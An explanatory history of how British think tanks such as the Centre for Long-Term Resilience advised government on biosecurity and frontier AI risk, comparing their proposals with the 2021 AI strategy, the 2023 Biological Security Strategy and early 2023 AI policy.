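# UK biosecurity and resilience advisers and the rise of frontier AI risk before the 2023 Bletchley summit

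## Who were the advisers, and why did they work on both pandemics and AI?

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit was about frontier AI, the government's term for general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. On 12 June that year, the government had also published a new Biological Security Strategy, its plan against natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats. A few British organisations advised officials on both subjects. The main one was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a small think tank in London. It is hard to tell whether the advisers' knowledge of biology helped make frontier AI a matter of national security, because much of the evidence comes from their own accounts.

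### The organisations and their people

Two former civil servants, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). Their careers are outlined in their profiles at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre where both held affiliations. Mercer trained as a lawyer, worked for a public affairs consultancy and became Head of External Affairs at the Department for International Development, where he also wrote speeches for the Secretary of State's office. Dannreuther worked in seven departments, most recently the Cabinet Office and International Development. CLTR says it was founded because ministers and officials focus on the urgent at the expense of the important. From an office in Whitehall, it offers them "extra hands" and practical proposals. It names effective altruism, a movement that looks for important and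 neglected problems, as one of several sources of its ideas.

By 2023 CLTR had three policy teams, covering biosecurity, AI and risk management, meaning how government as a whole identifies and prepares for dangers. Sophie Rose, its senior biosecurity policy adviser, described these teams in April 2024 in evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Engineering biology* (2024) inquiry. Rose had studied infectious disease epidemiology, worked as a disease modeller and held a fellowship at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Her senior colleague on biosecurity was Cassidy Nelson, who in 2021 had co-led the biosecurity group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute while sitting on CLTR's board.

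Jess Whittlestone led the AI work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). She had a doctorate in behavioural science and came from Cambridge, where she had been deputy director of a programme on the future of AI, according to CLTR's *Dr Jess Whittlestone*. CLTR announced her appointment as Head of AI Policy in *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*. She was the first policy specialist on its staff, and the other recruit ran operations. CLTR had come to public notice during a pandemic but hired for AI before biology, though it had biological advice from Nelson, who was on its board.

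Three research bodies at Oxford and Cambridge supplied most of the ideas. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge worked on both pandemics and AI. When the Cabinet Office asked for views on national resilience (a country's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from serious shocks), CSER responded with *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), which made recommendations on biological risk, climate, AI and defence systems. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford also worked on both. It had a biosecurity group, and in 2021 it still housed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI itself worked only on AI and the politics around it. Its listed papers from 2021 include one on which technologies count as strategic assets and another on China's influence over digital rules.

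The all-party parliamentary group for future generations provided a route into Parliament as well. The group acknowledges that CSER played a key part in establishing it. Sam Hilton, who helped to run the group, had spent five years as a civil servant working on subjects that included civil nuclear safety.

People moved easily between these bodies and often belonged to two at once. Whittlestone wrote for CSER in 2021 and for CLTR from 2022. Nelson was at FHI and on CLTR's board, as was Jade Leung, who at the time advised OpenAI on governance. So when CLTR, CSER and FHI made the same proposal to government, their judgements were not independent, because they came from one circle of colleagues.

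### Who decides in Whitehall

Advice on pandemics and AI could go to several parts of government. No 10, the Prime Minister's office, decides which subjects get the Prime Minister's attention. The Cabinet Office coordinates the other departments. In 2021 it contained the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which identified risks to the country, and the Cabinet Office later led the work on the 2023 biological strategy. The Office for AI handled AI policy in 2021, and the secretaries of state for business and for digital affairs both put their names to that year's national AI strategy. In February 2023 a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over AI policy. All of these bodies share a classified list of risks, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and the government publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register.

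Departments plan for the risks in the assessment, so its omissions leave them unprepared. The last Register before the pandemic estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza could cause up to 100 deaths. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), the CLTR report that became the fullest statement of the advisers' programme, traced the later difficulties to that estimate, because officials had prepared for influenza rather than a coronavirus and had no plan for a lockdown. The report acknowledged that Britain identified risks reasonably well by international standards, but said the method tended to leave out those that were improbable, new or hard to quantify.

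### The argument that joined the two subjects

Ord and his co-authors called such dangers extreme risks, meaning threats with high impact and global reach. These include global catastrophes, for which researchers often use the loss of a tenth of humanity as a rough measure, and existential risks, which would end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Climate change and nuclear war are also extreme risks, but CLTR left them aside because other people were already working on them. It chose biology and AI because it judged that policymakers gave them much less attention than their potential harm justified.

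Toby Ord's risk estimates also help explain the choice to work on both. Ord, a philosopher at FHI and the report's first author, had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source over the next hundred years. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021) reprinted the estimates for officials. It put unaligned AI (a system whose aims depart from those of the people it is meant to serve) at about 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, and the total at 1 in 6. AI and engineered pandemics together make up roughly four fifths of that total. For a reader who accepts these estimates, an organisation devoted to extreme risks should work on exactly these two, even though one concerns viruses and the other software.

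The table is also the weakest part of the case, because its figures are one scholar's considered judgements, which he called rough. They cannot be based on a record of past events, since an existential catastrophe has by definition never happened. But the advisers' requests to government and most of the reasoning did not depend on the exact figures.

The argument is roughly that a disaster of this size is unlikely in any one year, so a minister who ignores the risk will probably leave office before anything goes wrong. The official National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) makes this neglect worse. A House of Lords committee found in 2021 that it passed over risks with a low likelihood of occurring "within the next two years". *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022) made that finding central to its appeal to the Cabinet Office. Attention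 rises sharply after a crisis and then fades, and while it lasts it focuses on a repeat of the same crisis. Nobody can tell which extreme risk will come next, so, on this view, a government needs a permanent system that looks for all of them and obliges somebody to prepare, rather than a separate campaign after each disaster.

Cost came last and was probably the easiest part to sell. Ord estimated that his version of the scheme would cost £8.26 million a year, and CLTR compared that with the £300 billion or more that Covid-19 had cost Britain in 2020 alone. On those figures, the scheme would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of another such loss by about 1 in 36,000. That is a very small reduction, but nobody could show that the scheme would achieve it, because the benefit of a new Whitehall office cannot be inferred from the size of the disaster it is supposed to prevent.

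Covid-19 created a political opening, and the advisers argued that government should use it before public willingness to act faded, as immunity does. But they treated Covid-19 as a natural pandemic, and Ord attributed far less existential risk to natural pandemics than to engineered ones. Their papers therefore warn repeatedly against preparing for a repeat of the last crisis.

### What *Future Proof* proposed

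Ord and colleagues published *Future Proof* on 2 June 2021. Its eleven named authors and contributors came mainly from CLTR, FHI, CSER and GovAI. They wrote it for the coming Spending Review and included costs for many of the proposals. That week, Axios reported in *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) that the report's two chief concerns were artificial intelligence and biosecurity. On CLTR's page for the report, Ord and his co-authors graded the government's existing effort by colour, with red for almost complete neglect. They rated biosecurity amber to red and AI slightly better, at amber.

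Nelson, Gregory Lewis of FHI and Piers Millett, a former United Nations official who had worked on the Biological Weapons Convention, contributed the biosecurity chapter. They proposed making one body responsible for all biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, at a cost of £1 million a year. They also proposed a £3 million prize for software to make clinical metagenomics usable. In this technique, a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with a library of known pathogens, at about £100 a sample. They argued that in early 2020 the technique would have shown immediately that the new virus resembled SARS but was not SARS. A further £1 million a year would pay for a Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer between biologists and the security services. Finally, they said that companies that make DNA to order should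 check each order against the sequences of dangerous pathogens, and that the state should regulate the machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA.

The government had already turned down some of these ideas. In December 2020 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy called for a dedicated national centre for biosecurity, similar to one that Nelson and Lewis had set out at FHI that year. The government replied in March 2021 that it saw the need for a lasting approach, but it did not accept the proposal for a centre.

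The contributors to the AI chapter were Whittlestone, Leung and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. They divided the risks into misuse, accidents and slower structural harm, such as the concentration of power in a few firms or states, and added the longer-term possibility of a human-level system that did not share human objectives. They asked for £600,000 a year for the government to track AI progress itself, and £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service. They also wanted a commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, regular stress-testing of AI systems throughout their use, and a new Ministry of Defence definition of autonomous weapons, because the existing one was so demanding that no weapon under development would meet it. In a separate chapter on research, Haydn Belfield of CSER proposed the largest sum in the report, £35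 million a year, to provide free computing power for AI safety research and socially useful applications.

Hilton's chapter on risk management brought the two subjects together. It adapted the "three lines of defence" model used by banks and other large firms. The first line is the people responsible for a risk day to day, the second is an office that monitors every risk and can demand a better plan, and the third is an auditor independent of both.

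Ord's working paper proposes a system that would handle a risk such as a new respiratory virus in several stages. As the first line of defence, a Biological Security Risk Unit of two to six civil servants, probably in the health department, would write the plan and keep it current. A Chief Risk Officer, heading a new Office for Risk Management, would then formally assign the risk to a minister, test the plan, and rate both the probability of the event and the country's vulnerability to it. If the plan assumed influenza, the officer, who would have authority across government, ought to ask why at this stage. A National Extreme Risks Institute, legally independent and with a staff of 13, would look for weaknesses in the plan and send its findings to the officer. An oversight committee would receive the officer's reports, so that the officer did not depend solely on the Cabinet Secretary's goodwill.

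If the threat were an advanced AI system instead of a virus, the unit would be in the business department and would work on AI safety research, foresight and recruiting experts. The rest of the procedure would be the same. Ord wanted eight such units, including ones for the electrical grid, extreme climate change and defence. Officials responsible for pandemics and AI would have worked in different departments and met mainly through the Chief Risk Officer, although a research unit in the national funding body would have funded work on both.

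CLTR anticipated the complaint that this would create another silo, and replied that the lack of accountability was a bigger problem than poor coordination. It considered a cheaper option, in which the National Audit Office would take over the outside review, and objected only that auditors lack expertise in extreme risks. A harder problem is that a Chief Risk Officer can insist on a plan for AI but cannot judge its quality without specialists, whom CLTR itself said the government sorely lacked. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer partly conceded this in their 2022 paper, which compared the officer to a conductor who is not expected to play the solos.

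### AI as a subject of its own, 2021 to 2022

When *Future Proof* appeared, the government had already promised an AI strategy, a resilience strategy and a review of biological security, and the Future of Humanity Institute asked ministers to make extreme risks central to all three. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) followed on 22 September. It was mainly a plan for economic growth, but in a passage on the longer term, which Maas and colleagues quoted five days later, ministers said that government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual work.) They asked the Office for AI to coordinate an accurate assessment of such risks across departments. The government was to set up a way to spot emerging AI safety issues within six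 months, and in the longer run to work with national security, defence and leading researchers on ways to "mitigate catastrophic risks".

This was close to what Whittlestone, Leung and Anderljung had asked for in June, and CSER welcomed it as such, noting that government monitoring of AI had been a theme of its work for years. It is unclear who put the sentence there. In describing how they prepared the strategy, ministers credited the AI Council, a group of advisers from industry, universities and the public sector. They named its January 2021 roadmap, which made 16 recommendations, and a survey it ran with the Alan Turing Institute, and they thanked unnamed others who had shared their views. That passage does not mention CLTR, CSER or FHI. The timing and vocabulary are consistent with the advisers' influence, but equally consistent with officials having read the same books or the AI Council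 holding similar opinions.

The record is better for the House of Lords inquiry into risk assessment and risk planning, which reported later in 2021. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's written evidence to the committee, set out his whole scheme, and CSER also made a submission. The committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, a Government Chief Risk Officer and an independent audit of the government's risk management. These closely resemble the second and third lines of Ord's model, including the officer's title. But the committee could only make recommendations, and in spring 2024 CLTR was still briefing the Labour Party on a three-line structure, which suggests that the government had not built one to CLTR's satisfaction.

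After Whittlestone arrived, CLTR made a series of submissions and proposals on AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Work* lists evidence to a government review of computing power, dated 8 August 2022. On 22 September CLTR issued three sets of policy proposals, one each on AI, biosecurity and risk management. On 28 November it submitted evidence to an inquiry into the governance of AI, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. CLTR had therefore been lobbying on AI for months before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

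### Through biology, or beside it?

The documents from before 2023 offer little evidence that pandemic experts began to worry about AI because they noticed it could help somebody make a weapon.

*Future Proof* has separate contributors for its chapters on biology and AI. The AI chapter's example of misuse is synthetic images and videos for political disruption, not weapons. The words "biotechnology" and "AI" appear near each other mainly in lists of British scientific strengths. The nearest thing to a connection is a passage on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, which ends by recommending similar caution about dual-use research (work that can serve harmful as well as good ends) in other fields such as AI. This is an analogy, and does not suggest that an AI system might help someone to make a pathogen. CLTR likewise published its September 2022 proposals as three documents. In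 its list of past work, the earliest title to combine the subjects is a paper on AI and the development of biological weapons, dated 18 October 2023. The list gives only examples, so an earlier paper may exist, but Rose's account of her own work fits that timing. She told the Lords committee that in the year before April 2024 her work had narrowed to deliberate misuse, and that most of it now concerned either the screening of DNA orders or the risks where AI meets the life sciences, which places the change in about the spring of 2023.

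The advisers treated AI as a separate extreme risk alongside biological threats because they feared misaligned systems and accidents with existing ones. Covid-19 was the one extreme event that every minister had lived through, and the advisers constantly cited it as proof that a neglected danger could arrive and cost hundreds of billions of pounds. Officials who had accepted that lesson about viruses had a reason to listen when the same people turned to AI. The papers of 2021 and 2022 do not show how far any official reasoned this way, since they record the advisers' side of the conversation and very little of the government's.

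### Four grades of influence

Claims about the advisers' influence vary widely in strength, and the weakest rest on contact alone. Ord's biography in *Future Proof* lists the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office among the bodies he had advised, but gives neither the subject of his advice nor its result. A week after *Future Proof* came out, Matt Clifford, a technology investor, recorded a podcast about it with Mercer, Dannreuther and Lewis, mostly on biosecurity. In 2023 Clifford became the Prime Minister's representative for the Bletchley summit. He had certainly met its argument early, but the podcast is no evidence that he acted on it two years later.

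CLTR proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council in 2021, and by April 2024 the government had one, on which both Rose and Millett sat. The matching name is striking, but officials could have copied the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council without CLTR's help. *Future Proof* itself had suggested that council as a model.

The evidence that the advice was used is stronger, because it comes from the government itself. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2021, the day the AI strategy appeared. Also in 2021, Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, said in a speech that government needed to "follow and understand" the work of FHI on threats that included AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed her speech within days. Both ministers knew of the work and thought it worth citing, but their speeches did not commit any department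 to action.

The highest grade is for a difference that would not otherwise have happened. Showing this for the sentence on AGI in the 2021 strategy would take something like a dated draft without the sentence, plus testimony from the official who added it about whose argument had persuaded them. The strategy's credits are much weaker evidence, and so is an adviser's claim of success, however sincere, because advisers rarely see who else influenced the decision.

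## What did they contribute to the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, and what did it say about AI?

The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 is a better test of the advisers' influence than the AI strategy of 2021. CLTR and CSER had put many of their proposals in writing beforehand, and within days of publication they compared the strategy with what they had asked for. Several of their ideas about how government should organise itself appear in it in some form, although others had asked for most of the same things. The document contains very little about AI, and the advisers hardly raised the subject in their response.

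### Why the government replaced the 2018 strategy

The UK Government published its first *UK Biological Security Strategy* in July 2018, mainly to align work that separate departments were already doing. Ministers from more than one department signed it. Its four aims, which the 2023 version kept, were to understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological risks.

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) gave two reasons for replacing the 2018 strategy. The first was recent disease outbreaks. Covid-19 had killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, and the response would eventually cost the state an estimated £376 billion. The World Health Organization had also declared emergencies over Ebola and mpox since 2018, and an outbreak of bird flu was still going on. The second reason was the Integrated Review of March 2021, a government-wide statement of foreign and security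 policy, which called for a refresh of the 2018 strategy. The review said a terrorist group was likely to carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. Biological attack was already a national security concern in 2021, when the government's AI strategy treated advanced AI as a separate, long-term matter.

The new strategy set 15 outcomes for the country to reach by 2030. In his written statement to Parliament, *UK Biological Security Strategy 2023*, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden (2023) described its scope as future pandemics, biological weapons and accidents.

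### How outsiders took part

The Cabinet Office first issued an open call for evidence, and its biological security team then held a series of roundtables. Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* that they had contributed at both stages. Rose and Nelson wrote for CLTR, three of their co-authors worked at CSER, and the sixth author was Piers Millett, who by then was at Oxford and at a new international body for biosecurity standards. The six did not report who else came to the roundtables or what anyone said there. Answering an open call shows only that they had contact with the government. The roundtables are slightly better evidence of influence, since officials presumably chose whom to invite.

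In CSER's written evidence of March 2022, *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security Strategy*, Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022) argued for a national body to coordinate biological security policy. Their draft design had five parts: a steering committee, an administrative office, a group to develop and monitor the strategy, working groups on particular technologies, and an office for contact with industry and researchers. The body would follow new biological techniques continuously because, they argued, science policy tends to react to events and "a static rulebook will quickly become redundant".

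Hobson and his colleagues also recommended methods, including one in which a group of experts investigates a question, discusses it, makes estimates and then combines them. They suggested adding a "red team" to widen the range of scenarios that the others consider. Their four main recommendations were the coordinating body, a larger role for universities and civil society, better biosecurity education, and closer links between biological security and subjects such as climate change. None of the four, made eight months before ChatGPT's release, concerned AI.

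The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was only starting to build a biosecurity staff at that time. It announced in *CLTR appoints Sophie Rose to lead its biosecurity policy work* that she would develop its main recommendations on the subject. In oral evidence published by UK Parliament, she told peers in April 2024 that her work there over the previous two years had largely concerned emerging technologies and biological risk, so she probably started in about spring 2022. CLTR issued its biosecurity proposals in September 2022. In submissions to inquiries on Covid-19 and on emerging threats, and in a *Financial Times* opinion piece in February 2023, it pressed for a detailed plan for carrying out the new strategy.

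### Proposals and commitments compared

In their response, Rose and colleagues wrote that many of the commitments "reflect our organisations' respective recommendations". They claimed that the two agree, but did not say that their advice caused the commitments. Some commitments match the recommendations much more closely than others.

The advisers had their longest record on leadership. The UK Government made the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, responsible for the whole strategy and required the minister to report to Parliament every year. A senior responsible officer would oversee delivery until 2030 and answer to that minister. A new coordination unit in the Cabinet Office would support the officer, collect the latest assessments of biological threats and organise exercises.

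In 2021, *Future Proof* had proposed something more substantial than the new unit, a National Centre for Biosecurity that would prevent and prepare for large biological threats whatever their origin. The unit has a similar purpose and also covers natural, accidental and deliberate threats, but it is mainly a secretariat, and departments keep their own responsibilities. CLTR was also not alone in proposing a central body. Parliament's Joint Committee had asked for a national centre six months before *Future Proof* appeared, and Hobson and colleagues cited both when they asked for a coordinating body. Critics of the Covid-19 response had complained more generally that nobody knew who was responsible for what, as the Center for Global Development's *Britain Backs Biosecurity in its Revitalised National Strategy* noted in June 2023.

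External audit is the weakest match, although Rose and her co-authors were especially pleased about it. They saw an audit function in the new structure and linked it to the "three lines of defence" in *Future Proof*. They were referring to an advisory board on chemical, biological and radiological threats, made up of experts, innovators and investors from universities and industry. The senior responsible officer would appoint a group of departmental chief scientific advisers to convene the board, and so would indirectly choose the people meant to challenge the officer. Ord had proposed giving this job to a legally independent institute. The government did promise "independent challenge", which is part of what an audit provides, but the text of the strategy doesn't give the board the rights auditors normally have to inspect and to publish what they find.

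The Biosecurity Leadership Council is the closest match in name. Rose and colleagues traced the idea to a 2019 submission, before Covid-19 and two years before *Future Proof* proposed a budget for it. The government described the council as a permanent dialogue with industry on responsible innovation, which roughly means research and business that try to foresee and avoid harm. *Future Proof* had also proposed a liaison officer between biologists and the security services, but the strategy includes no such post. The two proposals for a council overlap, but officials already had a similar council to copy, and they credited nobody with the idea.

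Both the advisers and the government wanted "pathogen-agnostic" surveillance, which looks for any microbe in a sample instead of testing for one already on a list. The UK Government planned a National Biosurveillance Network that would begin by joining up existing systems for known threats. Later it would add metagenomics, for which *Future Proof* had suggested a software prize. The strategy makes metagenomics part of one of three research missions meant to attract public and private investment, but it does not include the prize.

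Officials already had plenty of relevant experience. British laboratories sequenced around 70,000 coronavirus genomes in one week of April 2022. Scientists had tested sewage for the virus at more than 300 treatment works, and the same technique later detected poliovirus in London. Three public agencies were already scoping metagenomic methods. Any of them could have proposed the network without reading *Future Proof*, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence.

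The government promised regular tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis, as well as larger national ones. It also said that it would collect the lessons centrally and follow them up. Rose and her co-authors singled this out for praise, because an exercise is of little use if nobody has to fix the weaknesses it finds. The only source the strategy cites for this passage is a 2021 report by the National Audit Office, the state's own auditor, on how well the government had prepared for Covid-19. This suggests that the commitment may have originated with the auditor, though a footnote cannot prove who persuaded the drafters.

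Two further commitments resemble CSER's evidence. The government would forecast each year how long-term trends might affect biological security, and publish a redacted version where it could. This partly meets the complaint that the National Security Risk Assessment looked only two years ahead, and is close to the continuous scanning Hobson and colleagues had wanted. Ministers also adopted a "One Health and climate focused approach", which treats the health of people, animals, plants and the environment as connected. CSER had asked for much the same, but the government had already committed to One Health in 2018, and several United Nations agencies promoted it.

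These matches show only that the advice and the strategy overlap. To document that officials used the advice, we would need a public sign from them that they had relied on it, and the strategy's text and footnotes do not mention CLTR, CSER or *Future Proof*.

Officials did invite CLTR to comment on the day. The UK Government's press release, *Dowden: world-class crisis capabilities deployed to defeat biological threats of tomorrow*, quoted three people from government (Dowden, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and the head of the UK Health Security Agency) and one from outside it, Cassidy Nelson of CLTR. She welcomed the 2030 goal and the accountability measures, and asked for "sustained resourcing and prioritisation". Press offices like to quote respected outsiders who welcome an announcement, so the quotation is good evidence that the Cabinet Office knew CLTR and valued its approval,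 but weak evidence that CLTR had changed the strategy's text.

### What the advisers thought was missing

Rose and her co-authors were most specific about milestones, asking for measurable targets for all 15 outcomes by September 2023. The government had sorted its commitments into short, medium and long term, but gave few of them a date or a measure of success. They suggested following the Cabinet Office's existing progress report on the 100 Days Mission, which named a lead and set milestones for each recommendation. The mission is an international aim to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

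According to the press release, spending on biological security was "now" more than £1.5 billion a year. On the day of publication, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Publication of the refreshed Biological Security Strategy* described this as an investment that accompanied the strategy. Later that week, Rose and her co-authors observed that nobody had made clear whether any of it was new. The word "now" would fit a total that included existing programmes. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the whole sum was for the Biothreats Radar, a planned system for bringing together data on biological threats. That looks like a mistake, since the press release describes the money as supporting several initiatives, including vaccine development and the identification of new diseases. The Stack also quoted Paul Blakeley of the Tony Blair Institute, who compared the figure with about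 £410 billion of public spending on the response to Covid-19.

The strategy's most important gap for the later argument about AI was the lack of a firm commitment to regulate DNA synthesis. *Future Proof* had asked for checks on DNA orders and regulation of laboratory machines that make DNA. The UK Government accepted that someone could misuse the technology to build new pathogens, but said only that its approach "could include" incentives for companies to screen sequences and customers, and requirements for selling or operating the machines. It would first discuss these measures with industry and universities through the new council.

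Rose and her co-authors wanted a formal commitment to pursue regulation of both. Such checks apply when a digital design becomes physical material, so they can work whether the customer took the design from a textbook, a colleague or an AI system. Because the government left the checks optional, a safeguard against AI-assisted misuse also remained optional, though neither side made that argument in June 2023.

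The advisers' two smaller requests were for a clear process for finding experts, including social scientists and specialists in misinformation, and for more research on measures other than drugs and vaccines, which take time to produce in an outbreak. The Center for Global Development similarly called the weak role of the social sciences the strategy's "one serious strategic omission". It also doubted whether a cross-departmental plan would break down the old divisions between departments.

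Some of these worries proved justified. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* later judged that implementation had been slower than expected in the first year. However, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* for July 2025 to July 2026 recorded that the Biothreats Radar was in operation.

### Every mention of AI in the strategy

AI or machine learning appears in eight passages in the main text of the 2023 strategy.

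| Place in the strategy | What the government wrote | How it presents AI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts under "The Risks" | Companies that use AI to discover drugs had 18 products in clinical trials by October 2022, up from none in 2020 | As a growing industry, with no danger stated |
| "The Opportunities" | Britain can encourage its life sciences and AI sectors to develop detection systems, tests, vaccines and treatments | Opportunity |
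| Case study on DeepMind | The company's AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins | Opportunity, with a note on precautions |
| Outcome 5, on responsible innovation | AI has uses in drug discovery, gene editing, radiography and other fields | Opportunity |
| Outcome 5, two paragraphs later | Robotics, machine learning and AI have made automated biology possible, "creating new cyberbiosecurity risk" | Risk |
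| Outcome 14, on vaccines and treatments | Machine learning and computer-aided design open the way to new drugs and vaccines | Opportunity |
| Science base, on national strengths | AI for health data across the population is a British strength | Opportunity |
| Science base, on skills | AI is one of the key areas for work on skills gaps | A need for more experts |

The glossary adds a general definition of AI, with examples such as speech recognition and translation. Two footnotes cite the 2022 *State of AI Report* by the technology investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, one for the drug trials and the other for the AI sector. Hogarth went on to chair the government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, but the drafters used the report only for facts about industry.

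The Biological Security Strategy does not mention chatbots, large language models or frontier AI, although ChatGPT had been public for more than six months when the strategy came out. Dowden's foreword and the press release do not mention AI at all.

AlphaFold gets the longest treatment. It is an AI-enabled biological tool, a specialised model that learns from biological data, and it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its components. The UK Government praised it for speeding up research on antibiotic resistance and for making more than 200 million predicted structures freely available. The case study also records that DeepMind consulted over 30 experts, some of them in biosecurity, before releasing the system and its database. So the drafters knew that a company might need to weigh the risks of publishing such a tool, but they presented the consultation as one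 firm's good practice and drew no policy from it.

The single warning is narrower than it may first appear because it concerns cyberbiosecurity, which The Stack explained as dealing with weak points where the life sciences meet information systems. Examples include an intruder gaining remote access to an automated factory for biological products and the irresponsible use of AI in biology, so the term can cover the misuse of AI tools. But the government did not define it in the strategy or describe a case, and the two academic articles behind the sentence date from 2018 and 2019. The warning also differs from the fear that later became prominent, that a general-purpose chatbot might give someone with little training the knowledge to make a weapon.

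The strategy already addressed parts of that fear without mentioning AI, and officials could have added AI in several obvious places. The government warned that more information online and a growing number of skilled researchers were making it harder to tell helpful research from harmful research. It promised to keep people from getting the "technology and knowledge" needed for biological weapons, and to work with journals and preprint sites on information that could be dangerous to publish. It also planned a programme to reduce the risks from biological data, which tools such as AlphaFold are trained on.

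According to the Center for Global Development, AI did not feature in the 2018 strategy. The Center read the new passages as an attempt to make Britain a responsible centre for AI with closer ties to the biological industries, so outside readers did not take the strategy for a warning about AI either. The Center's summary is fair, since seven of the eight passages concern science or industry and only one describes a danger.

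### An earlier warning, and a remark in brackets

Rose had given a more pointed warning earlier that year, which The Stack quoted in its report on the strategy. She said that machine learning "may eventually" make it easier to find new and deadlier pathogens and toxins, and that advances in making DNA opened new ways to acquire and produce biological weapons.

The warning is known only second-hand, from The Stack, which did not name the document it was quoting. The same report also quoted her call for the strategy to come with an implementation plan or be followed quickly by one. CLTR had made that request in its *Financial Times* piece in February, so the warning may well come from that piece or from a CLTR paper of about the same date.

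If the quotation is accurate, it is the earliest sign that CLTR's biosecurity staff saw AI as a possible aid to weapons, several months before CLTR's October 2023 report on the subject. It also fits Rose's later account of her work narrowing around that time. But the warning is cautious ("may eventually") and concerns the search for more dangerous agents, which is a task for specialised biological models. The quoted words do not mention chatbots or novices who need instructions.

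In June, the advisers did not complain that the government had ignored the point. The joint response mentions AI once, in brackets, as an example of how fast technology was changing. The remark supports a general request for better rules on responsible innovation, but the specific rules Rose and colleagues then proposed were about DNA synthesis. The summary published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists four requests for the government, on milestones, regulation, expertise and a range of responses to outbreaks, and none of them is about AI.

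The government and the advisers therefore differed less over AI than Rose's warning alone would suggest. She had identified a way machine learning could make biological weapons worse, while the government wrote of a vaguer risk from automation. Neither treated AI as a main concern of biological security in that week's documents. The advisers may have said more at the roundtables, or kept some concerns out of public papers to avoid giving anyone ideas. Biosecurity specialists often withhold concerns for that reason, but there is no particular evidence that these advisers did.

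Timing only partly explains why language models were left out. CSER sent its evidence in March 2022, before most officials had any reason to think about chatbots. But the drafters were still adding material in the spring of 2023 and could have added a sentence on language models just as easily. The strategy refers to a global health framework that the government launched that May, and to a vaccine centre on which construction began in April.

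The division of work in Whitehall may be a better explanation. The Cabinet Office led on biological security, and DSIT, the new science department, led on AI. But the strategy's framework also names DSIT as the lead for responsible innovation, the outcome that contains the cyberbiosecurity warning. DSIT was therefore responsible for the one passage in which the government described AI as a biological danger, and that passage still had no specific action on AI.

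## Why did the government turn to frontier AI risk in spring 2023?

The government turned to frontier AI risk mainly in April and May 2023, through its AI policy, while the Cabinet Office was finishing its work on biology. By 12 June, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed "existential threats" from AI with the heads of three leading companies and announced an international summit on AI safety. Ten weeks before that announcement, his ministers had published an AI policy with one sentence on such threats. The Biological Security Strategy, published on 12 June, contained almost nothing about AI.

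### What ministers thought in March

The UK government first responded to ChatGPT with a plan to catch up. *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), an update of the 2021 statement of foreign and security policy, cited ChatGPT and Google's Bard as evidence of the "powerful potential" of foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Ministers promised a task force of government and industry, reporting to the Prime Minister and the science secretary, to "advance UK sovereign capability" in these models. It would first recommend action and investment to benefit society and the economy. Ministers expected the models to affect security as well as prosperity, but they gave the task force no work on safety. The document applied the term "existential threats" to climate change and biodiversity loss.

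Ministers also placed the two subjects in different parts of the plan, with foundation models under "strategic advantage" and the forthcoming Biological Security Strategy under resilience. RUSI's *UK Integrated Review Refresh*, a guide from a defence think tank, dates the plan's publication to 13 March, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4.

The UK government's AI white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), followed on 29 March. In it, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked existing regulators to apply five general principles to the uses of AI in their own sectors. She planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law, because legislating too early could burden businesses. Catastrophic risk appears in a box on risk assessment. A central team would monitor unlikely but very serious dangers, and ministers' two examples were existential risks from artificial general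 intelligence and "AI biosecurity risks". According to the same box, a pro-innovation approach involves "tolerating a certain degree of risk".

Critics later treated that short sentence as a dismissal, but ministers did give the central team the job of keeping a register of AI risks across the economy, consulting technical experts and proposing a remedy when a risk fell outside every regulator's remit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed an AI programme at Cambridge, called the sentence encouraging in comments published by CSER. He was also pleased that ministers were considering whether to monitor the computing power that companies use to train models, and whether to require them to report models above a certain size.

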